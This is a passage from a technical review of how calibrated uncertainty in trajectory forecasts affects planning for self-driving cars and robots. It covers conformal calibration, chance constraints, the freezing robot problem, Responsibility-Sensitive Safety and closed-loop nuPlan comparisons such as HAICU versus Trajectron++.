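Lane changes fell short of both targets, even though they were calibrated separately. (The "roundabout" scenes are in fact pick-up and drop-off areas.) The size of the regions is a bigger problem. At intersections they averaged 691 m², the area of a circle with a radius of almost 15 m, and no car could cross while avoiding a region that large. Shu and colleagues therefore mark the moment after which a forecast is too uncertain to use. With 80% regions, that moment came 1.1 seconds into the eight-second forecast at intersections and 3.9 seconds into it in normal driving.

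The coverage figures are also generous, because a forecast counts as correct if the true path stays inside the region around any one of the predicted modes. That mode isn't known in advance, so the planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them. The table gives only the average area per mode. Shu and colleagues also propose updating the calibration during driving, using true trajectories from roadside sensors, but they have not tested this.

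### Calibrating in training or afterwards

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue for building calibration into training, and do so by matching the distribution of $d^2$ to the chi-squared distribution. Conformal prediction needs a separate calibration set, and small pedestrian datasets contain little data to set aside for one. Their more fundamental objection is that resizing a region afterwards does not improve the underlying forecast. If a predictor gives the same covariance to a pedestrian at the kerb and one walking steadily along the pavement, applying a single radius still gives both regions the same size. *f-Cal* (2021) also builds calibration into training, on the grounds that networks trained on the NLL are typically not calibrated.

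*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which corrections made after training failed under distribution shift. It proposes a training loss that favors low uncertainty when the error is small and high uncertainty when it is large. On 600,000 scenes that included unfamiliar places and weather, this loss raised the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19% for two predictors, and reduced the displacement error by 2% and 5%. A high correlation does not guarantee correct coverage, however, because a predictor can rank its forecasts perfectly by uncertainty and still make every region half the size it should be.

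Correcting uncertainty estimates after training works on a finished predictor and need not change its central forecasts. Matching the distribution of $d^2$ during training does not by itself keep those forecasts accurate, so Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues add a separate term that penalises the distance between predicted and true positions. A training loss also improves calibration only on the training data, with no guarantee for new data, whereas conformal prediction guarantees coverage as long as the new data resemble the calibration set. Distribution shift can make both approaches unreliable, so the argument of Kose and colleagues is not a reason to omit the correction.

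CCTR uses both a training term and a correction network, and Cao and colleagues also tested it without each one. The ECE rose from 0.134 to 0.147 without the correction network, and to 0.137 without the training term. The gap between predicted variance and squared error was larger without the training term than without the correction network, as expected, because the training term minimises this gap directly. Given this and the problem with the ECE, the comparison does not settle the dispute.

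In the motorway results, Chugh and Dorn's ensemble and dropout versions had almost the same coverage after conformal correction, but the dropout regions were 24% wider on average (2.61 m against 2.11 m). This suggests that the correction fixes coverage, while the quality of the original forecast determines how much road the planner has to avoid. A developer with enough data should therefore train for good forecasts and still calibrate on held-out cases. With a few hundred cases, it is probably better to fit one factor or one radius than a correction network with many parameters.

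### Systems without a separate predictor

All these methods need a forecast to compare with what happened. Some driving systems have no separate predictor and use one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a plan. Whether their uncertainty can be checked depends on their intermediate outputs.

Cao and colleagues describe several such designs from 2019 to 2021. One gives each place and moment a score, which is higher where other road users are likely to be. These scores rank places by danger, but they aren't probabilities, so they have no stated coverage to test. Other designs forecast which parts of the road will be occupied or free. If these forecasts give probabilities, they can be checked, because one in ten of the squares given a 10% chance of being occupied should turn out to be occupied. But if they don't identify individual road users, nobody can calculate displacement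 errors or measure coverage separately for cyclists and cars.

Cao and colleagues compared two end-to-end systems with their own corrected predictor paired with an NMP planner. The end-to-end systems had planning errors of 2.30 and 2.42, compared with 2.15 for the separate predictor and planner. The difference is small, and results from 2019 and 2021 systems are weak evidence of what end-to-end networks can do in 2026.

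Commercial systems handle prediction differently. In August 2024, Prashar described Waymo's system as a neural network that predicts the behaviour of other road users, followed by a planner that optimises the path. Those predictions can be compared with outcomes. Prashar described Tesla's system as a search over possible interactions with other road users, combined with a neural network trained on paths optimised in advance. This implies some representation of what others may do, but it may not include probabilities that an outsider could check.

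If a system outputs only a plan, engineers can test how often it collides or brakes hard, but not whether it was overconfident about a particular pedestrian. Having the system also output a forecast helps only if the plan depends on that forecast, because a network could output well-calibrated occupancy probabilities but choose its path from other internal signals. One way to check is to alter the forecast, for example by adding a pedestrian to the road ahead, and see whether the plan changes.

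## Turning predicted uncertainty into a safe speed

Suppose a car ahead is braking, and the forecast is that it will stop 25 m in front of a self-driving car. The self-driving car must be able to stop within that distance, minus a margin for error in the forecast. Let $v$ be its speed, $t$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking deceleration, $g$ the predicted gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the other car's stopping position along the lane. The condition is then

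$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le g-k\sigma .$$

The term $vt$ is the distance covered before the brakes act, $v^2/2a$ is the braking distance, and $k$ sets the accepted risk. If forecast errors are Gaussian, the other car stops more than 3.09 standard deviations short of its predicted position once in 1,000 cases, so $k=3.09$ means a risk of one in 1,000. This one-dimensional figure is correct here because only errors along the lane and towards the self-driving car matter. Solving for the speed gives

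$$v_{\max}=-at+\sqrt{a^2t^2+2a\,(g-k\sigma)} .$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the limits are as follows.

| Stated sigma | Margin | Highest speed | Risk if the true sigma is 1 m | Risk if the true sigma is 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 m | 13.5 m/s | 0.1% | 15% |
| 2 m | 6.2 m | 12.3 m/s | under one in a billion | 2% |
| 3 m | 9.3 m | 11.1 m/s | practically zero | 0.1% |

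A system that predicts a sigma of 1 m when the true value is 3 m drives at 13.5 m/s with a margin of only 1.03 true standard deviations. Its risk is 15%, or 150 times what its designers accepted. The opposite mistake slows the system by 2.4 m/s, which adds 1.6 seconds over 100 m.

Many of these collisions would be at low speed. If the other car stops 6 m short of its predicted position, the self-driving car brakes from 13.5 m/s and hits it at 5.9 m/s (21 km/h). The calculation also assumes that the forecast stays the same until the self-driving car starts to brake. In practice, the planner gets a new forecast several times a second and can slow the self-driving car as soon as the other car brakes harder than expected.

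The factor 3.09 depends on the shape of the distribution far from its centre, where there are few data. Pedestrians were outside the 3-sigma regions of the Social-LSTM predictor described earlier about ten times as often as a Gaussian would imply. A planner can avoid assuming a shape by using Cantelli's inequality, as *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) does. The inequality needs only the mean and variance, and it limits the probability of an error beyond $k$ standard deviations in one direction to at most $1/(1+k^2)$. For $k=3.09$ that limit is 9.5%. Guaranteeing a probability of at most one in 1,000 requires $k=31.6$, so even a sigma of 1 m would need a margin of 31.6 m, which is more than the whole 25 m gap.

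A single Gaussian can also leave out a mode. For example, the other car might have a 2% chance of braking much harder and stopping only 15 m ahead. A car travelling at 13.5 m/s would almost certainly hit it if that happened, so the collision risk is at least 2%, however accurate the sigma of the main forecast is.

### Chance constraints, keep-out areas and costs

The stopping formula covers one car in one lane. A planner that can also steer needs a more general rule, most commonly a chance constraint, which caps the probability of collision at a set limit. Among the plans that meet this limit, the planner picks the one with the lowest total penalty for things like travel time and harsh braking.

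One way to enforce the limit is to mark out an area that the vehicle's centre must not enter. Shah and colleagues start with the ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability, and enlarge it by the shapes of both vehicles. Two parallel cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, overlap if their centres are less than 4.5 m apart lengthwise and less than 1.8 m apart sideways. With standard deviations of 2 m along the lane and 0.3 m across it, the 95% ellipse extends 4.9 m and 0.7 m from the predicted position. The keep-out area then extends 9.4 m ahead and behind, but only 2.5 m to each side, so the vehicle can still pass in the next lane. This construction assumes the vehicles are parallel, which is wrong when one is turning at a junction.

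Shah and colleagues call this the smallest area that guarantees the stated probability. It is the smallest that avoids every position in the ellipse, but a smaller one would be enough to limit collisions. At the edge of the area, a collision requires the other vehicle to be at least 2.45 standard deviations from its predicted position in one direction. The probability of that is at most 0.7%, so a planner with a nominal 5% limit is about seven times more cautious than necessary.

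The alternative is to calculate the collision probability directly, by adding up the probabilities of all positions in which the vehicle and pedestrian would touch. This is more exact, but it can make a dangerous path look safe when uncertainty is large. Suppose the two collide if their centres come within 0.5 m. If the vehicle drives through the pedestrian's predicted position, the probability of a collision at that moment is $1-e^{-0.5^2/2\sigma^2}$. With a sigma of 0.5 m this is 39%, but above about 3.5 m it falls below 1%. A planner with a 1% limit would then accept a path straight through the pedestrian's most likely position, because the pedestrian is unlikely to be at any particular spot. A keep-out area always includes the predicted position and grows with sigma, so an underconfident prediction slows the vehicle down instead of making the planner accept a dangerous path.

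A third approach weighs harm against delay instead of setting a limit. The planner minimises the delay plus the probability of each possible collision multiplied by its severity, so a slow bump counts for less than a fast crash. In the 25 m example, slowing from 13.5 to 11.1 m/s over 100 m adds 1.6 seconds. That is worthwhile if a collision is at least as bad as 11 seconds of delay when the true sigma is 3 m, or 27 minutes when it is 1 m. Almost anyone would accept a 27-minute delay to avoid a crash, so a risk of one in 1,000 is too high for a situation that arises every day.

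A planner can also use costs to compare different kinds of manoeuvre. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. With the braking figures used above, the car would need 26 m to stop. It could keep its speed and move 1 m out of its lane, so that it would miss a pedestrian who stepped into the road. The planner must weigh a certain but minor breach of lane rules against an unlikely but serious collision. Any such cost requires somebody to choose the weights, whereas a collision limit is easier to state and check.

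### From one moment to a whole journey

Shah and colleagues limit the risk at each moment separately, which does not limit the risk of the whole plan. The usual remedy is to split the permitted risk between moments, as in the conformal method described earlier. This works because, by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. As *CC-VPSTO* (2024) explains, the planner must also split the risk between obstacles. If a total limit of 1% is split equally across 20 moments and ten pedestrians, the permitted risk of hitting each pedestrian at each moment is 0.005%.

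For Gaussian errors, making the limit 200 times stricter raises $k$ only from 2.33 to 3.89, so the margin grows by two-thirds. That small increase depends entirely on the Gaussian tail. Conformal prediction doesn't assume Gaussian errors, but it would need at least 19,999 calibration cases to guarantee 0.005%.

Boole's inequality also overstates the risk, because it counts a collision lasting several moments several times. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) points out that the overstatement grows as the moments get closer together. If a path has a risk of 0.1% at each of ten moments, the sum is 1%. Checking the same path ten times as often raises the sum to about 10%, so the planner may reject a path that is safe enough. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) derives tighter bounds that account for the dependence between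 moments. The planner can instead sample complete futures and count how many contain a collision, but showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% takes 3,000 samples without a collision.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a shortcut that can underestimate the risk instead. For a drone flying near a walking person, it treats the highest collision risk at any one moment as the risk of the whole path. This is correct only if every possible future with a collision includes one at the riskiest moment. With 20 moments and a 1% limit on the risk at each, the true risk could be as high as 20%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that replanning makes up for it because the drone can change course if the risk increases.

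Replanning helps within one encounter, but risk still builds up over many. A car that accepts a collision risk of 0.1% in each of 60 separate encounters an hour has a 5.8% chance of at least one collision in that hour. To average one collision in 10,000 hours, it would have to limit the risk per encounter to about one in 600,000. For a Gaussian that means $k=4.65$, and no ordinary dataset can confirm that errors are Gaussian that far into the tail.

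The planner's own choices can also reduce the coverage of its regions. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) studies drones that fly through tunnels using maps degraded by smoke or fog. It calibrates a keep-out area around the walls to contain 90% of the truly unsafe map cells, but notes that this coverage may not hold in the cells the drone enters. The planner looks for cells that appear free, and some appear free only because the map shows a wall too far away, so the drone may enter these cells more often than if it chose cells at random. The same could happen in traffic, where a planner that chooses the largest predicted gap will tend to choose gaps that the predictor has overestimated.

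### When no path is free

Larger margins reduce the risk of collision, but if they are too large, they block every path. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Suppose two people are walking towards a robot, 3 m apart. If the robot and each person are 0.5 m wide, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.5 m from each person's centre, which leaves a 2 m band to aim for. If the forecast two seconds ahead has a sigma of 0.5 m, each 95% circle has a radius of 1.22 m. The robot then needs 1.72 m on each side, or 3.44 m in total, so it can't pass between them with that margin, though it could if sigma were halved.

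Larger margins do not always prevent collisions either. *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) tested a planner called MADER with boxes of up to 3 m around predicted positions to allow for uncertainty. As the boxes grew, deadlocks became much more frequent and collisions increased somewhat. MADER performed best with no boxes. Larger boxes forced the robot to move further from its intended path to avoid them.

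The planning method can add unnecessary caution. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, observe that a planner with a risk limit may produce plans with a risk far below it. They run several planners in parallel with different limits, estimate the real risk of each plan, and choose the least cautious plan that is still below the permitted risk.

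Lowering the required probability until a path appears does weaken it. Kim and Kim object that a robot doing this no longer avoids the area that its designers calibrated. They keep the area fixed and change how the robot's speed is limited near it. For each cell of the keep-out area, they require

$$d-m-\frac{v_n^2}{2a}\ge 0,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the cell, $m$ is a margin for the drone straying from its planned path, and $v_n$ is the speed towards the cell. This is the stopping formula applied in each direction separately. A drone flying parallel to a wall has $v_n=0$, so the wall does not slow it down, while a rule based on its total speed would. In 189 simulated flights through a tunnel with each method, their drone entered the keep-out area at least once in 8 flights, against 27 for the usual method, and reached its goal in 132, against 126. The difference in goals could be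 due to chance. In 15 flights, the drone never took off towards its goal because every plan began too close to the keep-out area.

A different response is to reduce the uncertainty that the planner considers. Trautman's later doctoral thesis at Caltech describes how Du Toit and Burdick did this with replanning. Because the robot will observe people again before it reaches them, the planner keeps the predicted uncertainty at the level of the measurement noise instead of letting it grow over time. This opens many gaps that would otherwise be closed, and it is sensible as long as the robot can still stop or turn when the new observations arrive, which a fast car often can't do.

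Trautman's main argument is that even perfect forecasts would not solve the problem. If the two people in the example walk 0.9 m apart, there is no room for the robot even when sigma is zero. More generally, as a crowd grows in a fixed space, people's future paths fill it and leave no free route. Adding uncertainty can only make this worse. People walk through such crowds because they make room for each other.

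Trautman therefore models the robot and the people together, with a joint probability distribution $p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)$ over all their paths, where $f_R$ is the robot's path, $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the people's paths, and $z$ is the observations so far. Paths on which everyone moves aside a little are more probable than paths on which people collide, so the robot can expect a gap to open. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people always yield to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. In the joint model, if a person doesn't move aside, that is evidence that they aren't cooperating, and the robot goes around them.

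Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. The planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. This is good evidence that cooperation matters in a crowd of people walking at similar speeds. It is weaker evidence for cars, because a pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to give way has much less chance to correct the mistake. Cooperation is also hard to calibrate from recordings, because the people in them were not reacting to the robot.

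### Widening the forecast after a surprise

A robot can also be cautious only when the person it is watching becomes hard to predict. Fisac and colleagues assume that people usually walk directly towards a goal, and give each possible action $u$ from position $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$, where $Q$ is higher for actions that lead more directly to the goal. The number $\beta$ expresses how well this model explains the person's behaviour. When $\beta$ is large, the forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal, and when $\beta$ is near zero, all directions are about equally likely.

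The robot estimates $\beta$ from the person's movements. It starts with probabilities for about ten possible values, and after each movement it raises the probability of the values that predicted the movement well. In a simplified case, $\beta$ is either 10 or 0.05, with equal probability at first, and the person can step directly toward the goal or to the side, two actions whose $Q$ values differ by 0.5. With $\beta=10$, the person should choose the direct step 99.3% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$, only 51% of the time. One step to the side raises the probability of the low value from 50% to 99%, and the forecast widens at once. The high value becomes more likely again only after seven direct steps. Fisac and colleagues gradually discount old observations, which speeds up this recovery.

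They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying among them, with a collision limit of 1%. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone's model included, adapting $\beta$ made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the model did not include, the adaptive drone usually stayed further from them than drones with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or 0.05, and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that the model did not include, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

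Surprisingly, the drone with the widest forecast, $\beta=0.05$, came closer to people than the adaptive one. Fisac and colleagues do not explain this, but the flaw in direct collision probabilities may be the cause. Their test area was 3.66 m wide, and the drone had to avoid a 0.3 m wide square around the person. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that square would contain less than 1% of the probability, although allowing for the drone's tracking error would increase this.

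The test shows little about faster robots because the drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s and the people in the recordings could not react to it. The method also widens the forecast only after the person has done something unexpected. At 13.5 m/s, a car that needs half a second to detect the change travels almost 7 m in that time. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to make the method's calculation faster.

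### Uncertainty in the robot's own motion

The stopping formula treats the braking deceleration as known. On a road with wet patches, it may be uncertain by 10%, which makes the braking distance from 13.5 m/s uncertain by about 1.5 m. If this error is independent of the forecast error, the variances add, and the maximum safe speed for a forecast sigma of 1 m falls from 13.5 to 12.7 m/s. Slowing down reduces the uncertainty in braking distance, but not the uncertainty about another driver.

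OCULAR, which Luís Marques and Dmitry Berenson present in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, lets a robot learn where to do so. It calibrates the robot's forecast of its own next position and speed in these steps:

1. The robot drives on various surfaces and records its speed, its commanded acceleration, a camera image of the ground ahead, and how far its next state was from the forecast.
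2. A neural network compresses each image, in one experiment to six numbers.
3. A decision tree uses the speed, acceleration and compressed image to sort the records into groups with similar errors.
4. Conformal prediction, applied to records not used to build the tree, gives each group its own factor for enlarging or shrinking the covariance.

The planner penalizes the size of the resulting covariance. On a surface that looks like ice, high speeds fall into groups with large errors, so the planner tends to choose low speeds. The robot need not have driven on that stretch of ice before, but its calibration data must include similar ice.

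Marques and Berenson simulated a robot that had to cross slippery areas where it moved 30% further than its model predicted. Without calibration, its 90% regions contained the true next state only 6% of the time on the slippery floor. A single calibration factor for all surfaces raised this to between 62% and 72%, but made the regions on normal floor at least 40 times larger than necessary. With OCULAR, the regions contained the true next state at least 90% of the time on both surfaces. In 120 runs on four maps, the uncalibrated robot reached all its goals without a collision 12 times, the robot with a single factor never did, and the robot with OCULAR always did. A version without camera images also always succeeded, but it drove slowly everywhere and needed 2% to 7% more steps.

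The failures with a single factor show that too much uncertainty can cause both freezing and collisions. On the four maps, every plan the robot considered overlapped an obstacle and received a large penalty. The planner therefore chose between them mainly by progress towards the goal, and the robot crashed. On a simulated icy road with a narrow passage, the same kind of correction made the robot run out of time in every trial.

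OCULAR guarantees coverage for only one step ahead. The planner looks eight or nine steps ahead, and Marques and Berenson make no claim about safety over all of those steps. They also assume that the robot perceives obstacles perfectly, and they have tested OCULAR only in simulation. Margins for a robot's own motion can also be wrong in new conditions. Kim and Kim used earlier flights to set a margin of 4 cm, but in the test flights the drone strayed further than that in about 10% of measurements, twice as often as intended.

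### Worst-case rules

All the methods above need a probability that somebody has to estimate. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead assumes limits on what other road users can do, and requires the car to be safe as long as they stay within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. For a car at speed $v_r$ following another at speed $v_f$, the smallest safe distance is

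$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\rho$ is the response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ the most that the rear car may accelerate during it, $a_{\text{brake}}$ the least that it will brake afterwards, and $a_{\text{front}}$ the hardest that the front car is assumed to brake.

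The first three terms are the stopping distance of a rear car that was still accelerating when the front car began to brake. The last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 6 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front one. The safe distance is then 13.1 m. If the distance falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within its response time, and $d_{\min}$ is defined so that this leaves it enough room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that a car following the rule will never hit another from behind, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse.

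Other rules forbid reckless cutting in, require care where visibility is poor, and state that right of way "is given, not taken". If everyone followed all the rules, there would be no accidents. RSS is meant to keep a car from causing an accident, but it can't keep the car from being in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent them from hitting it.

The main argument for RSS is that very small probabilities are almost impossible to verify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A worst-case rule can be proved once and then checked for every command, using only the current positions and speeds.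 The rule still works if the predictor is badly overconfident.

However, the limits are guesses about how people behave. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 2.3 m sooner, and the rear car may hit it. Assuming it could stop instantly would raise the safe distance to 24.5 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to choose reasonable values. Some drivers will exceed any value that permits normal driving, so the value is in effect a quantile of human behaviour, like $k\sigma$, but without a stated probability. RSS also can't protect a car from something the car hasn't detected, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, using probabilities.

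Industrial robots that work near people often follow a similar rule, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must be able to stop before a person walking straight towards it could reach it. Suppose the person is assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s, and a robot arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop. In that time the person can cover 0.64 m and the arm about 0.25 m, so the arm must start to react when the person is 0.89 m away, plus an allowance for sensor error. This works well in a factory, where a robot can stop with little disruption and nobody is following close behind it.

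On a street, the same assumption would force a car to crawl past every pedestrian close to its path. A pedestrian on the kerb, 1 m from that path, could be in front of the car in half a second at 2 m/s, and a car travelling at 13.5 m/s needs 22 m to stop. With a sharp forecast, the car needs to slow down only for pedestrians who are likely to step out. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for systems that override unsafe commands. Worst-case versions were too cautious, while probabilistic versions offered a weaker guarantee that was also harder for users to understand.

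A planner can use both approaches for different parts of the problem. Fisac and colleagues use a worst-case bound for how far the drone can stray from its planned path, which they calculate from its physics and an assumed limit on disturbances such as wind. They use probabilities for the person, whose behaviour has no useful physical bound. A car could similarly use calibrated forecasts to choose its speed and RSS to set a minimum following distance, which would apply even if a forecast were overconfident.

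## Tests of whether better calibration makes planning safer

The stopping formula shows how a wrong sigma changes a car's speed, but the effect on a full planner is harder to predict. A full planner also steers, and a new forecast may let it correct a mistake before the mistake matters. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect by having the planner drive, usually in simulation.

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at each recorded moment, but the vehicle keeps following the human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle follows the planner's path, so braking late at one moment leaves less room at the next. The other road users in a closed-loop test either repeat their recorded motion whatever the vehicle does, or follow a simple driver model that reacts to it.

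The type of test can affect the result. Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024) compared two predictors, one measurably better than the other, and found only minor differences between the plans they led to. Shah and colleagues describe this as an open-loop test and argue that resetting the vehicle hides errors that would otherwise build up. The plans could also be similar because calibration hardly matters, and only closed-loop tests can show which explanation is right.

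### Lower prediction error does not guarantee better driving

Most prediction benchmarks are open-loop and rank predictors by displacement error. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that ranking holds once a planner uses the forecasts. It ran six learned predictors in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. The other road users replayed their recorded motion. nuPlan gives each scene a score from 0 to 1 that combines progress, comfort and safety, and is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

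The predictor MTR-Mini ranked fifth of the six on displacement error but had the best driving score, 0.85, with a planner that prepares for several modes at once. Wayformer, the most accurate predictor, scored 0.84. Taking the best of six guesses, the average error was 0.64 m for MTR-Mini and 0.50 m for Wayformer, a difference that evidently mattered little. Larger differences in accuracy do matter, since the same planner scored 0.75 with simple extrapolation of current motion and 0.88 with perfect forecasts. Its driving got worse only when the average error exceeded about 1.3 m.

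A second planner considered only each road user's most probable trajectory. Even with perfect forecasts, it scored 0.75 and caused collisions in 6 of the 50 scenes, compared with 1 for the first planner. It did as well with simple extrapolation as with the best learned predictors. It did worst with Autobot, whose forecasts changed most from one moment to the next. A predictor that gives a left turn a probability of 51% at one moment and 49% at the next may be perfectly calibrated, but that small change will make a planner that considers only the most probable trajectory change its plan.

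Tests with robots in crowds also suggest that more accurate predictions don't always improve navigation much. In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the predictor that gave the best navigation was not consistently the most accurate. *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (2026) found that the accuracy of forecasts for groups of pedestrians only marginally affected navigation. Larger gains in accuracy can still help. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), Aslam, Derajic and colleagues replaced a constant-velocity forecast with a learned one on a physical robot. The learned predictor cut prediction error by up to 76% in sparse crowds, and the robot moved more safely and smoothly in dense ones.

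Open-loop tests can still be informative, depending on the metric. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving systems. A combined open-loop score ranked them in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Earlier research had found no reliable correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance.

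### Two similar predictors with one planner

None of these tests isolates calibration. Shah and colleagues come closer because they compare two learned predictors that are almost identical. Trajectron++ forecasts from road users' recent motion. HAICU has the same design but also uses the perception system's class probabilities, for example 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. These two predictors and the constant-velocity baseline each supplied forecasts to the planner with the keep-out areas described earlier, in nuPlan scenes where other road users reacted to the car.

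The nuPlan data contain no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its extra input in this test. Any advantage had to come from its training on other data. The results for eight-second forecasts follow, with standard errors for the score.

| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error, best of five | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| NLL | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
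| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Progress, relative to the human driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Driving score | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

HAICU had the worst displacement error and the best driving score. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for this kind of planner, the quality of the whole distribution matters more than the accuracy of its centre. HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over constant velocity is only about 1.2 times the standard error. With three-second forecasts, the scores were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70, with no clear differences between them.

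The conclusion about distributions is less certain than the score. NLL did not predict driving quality, since the constant-velocity baseline drove better than Trajectron++ despite a far worse NLL of 1,720. ECE does not explain the ranking either, because it was nearly the same for all three predictors at eight seconds and best for the baseline at three seconds.

Shah and colleagues call HAICU better calibrated because it has lower NLL and lower entropy, but entropy measures sharpness. The entropy of a two-dimensional Gaussian is $1+\ln 2\pi+\tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma$, so the reported averages correspond to a typical standard deviation of 0.95 m for HAICU and 2.4 m for Trajectron++. HAICU therefore had the same ECE as Trajectron++ with prediction regions about one-sixth the area. Gneiting and colleagues prefer the sharper of two equally calibrated forecasts, which makes HAICU's forecast the better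 one, but the experiment tests the effect of sharpness more than that of calibration.

The planner also forecasts the self-driving car's own motion and projects that forecast onto the route to get its target path. In the baseline, at least, this forecast comes from the same constant-velocity model as the forecasts for other road users. Some of the differences in score may therefore be unrelated to uncertainty about other road users.

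A higher score does not necessarily mean fewer collisions, because the score also rewards progress and comfort. Shah and colleagues do not report collisions separately. Their direct measure of safety is time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if everything kept its current velocity. HAICU's value of 2.5 s has a standard error of 0.65 s, so its lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance.

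### Making the covariances larger or smaller

Shah and colleagues then changed the stated uncertainty directly by multiplying every covariance by a factor between 1/4 and 5 before passing it to the planner. They kept the predicted positions and mode probabilities the same. A factor of 1/4 halves the length and width of each uncertainty region.

| Factor | HAICU progress | HAICU time to collision | HAICU score | Trajectron++ score |
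|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.70 | 2.3 s | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 2.4 s | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | 2.3 s | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.2 s | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.8 s | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.8 s | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 2.4 s | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.0 s | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Reducing HAICU's covariances to a quarter of their size raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 and shortened the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 s. Shah and colleagues interpret this as trading safety for progress, as the stopping formula would predict. However, enlarging the covariances also shortened the time to collision, and the standard errors were 0.7 to 0.9 s, so none of these changes is clear.

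In the scaling test, HAICU scored highest with its covariances cut to a third, but the gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is within the error bars. Unscaled HAICU had also scored 0.79 in the main comparison, more than any scaled version. Shah and colleagues conclude that HAICU is underconfident. The scaling test is weak evidence for that, because this planner's keep-out areas are larger than its stated risk limit requires. Such a planner could do better with smaller keep-out areas even if the covariances were exactly right.

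The harm from large covariances is clearer. HAICU's score fell from 0.77 at a factor of 1/3 to 0.64 at a factor of 5, and Trajectron++'s score fell from 0.58 to 0.47. Shah and colleagues describe Trajectron++'s response as erratic, which fits its progress and time to collision, but its score declines fairly steadily. Enlarging every covariance as a precaution may therefore make the car drive worse.

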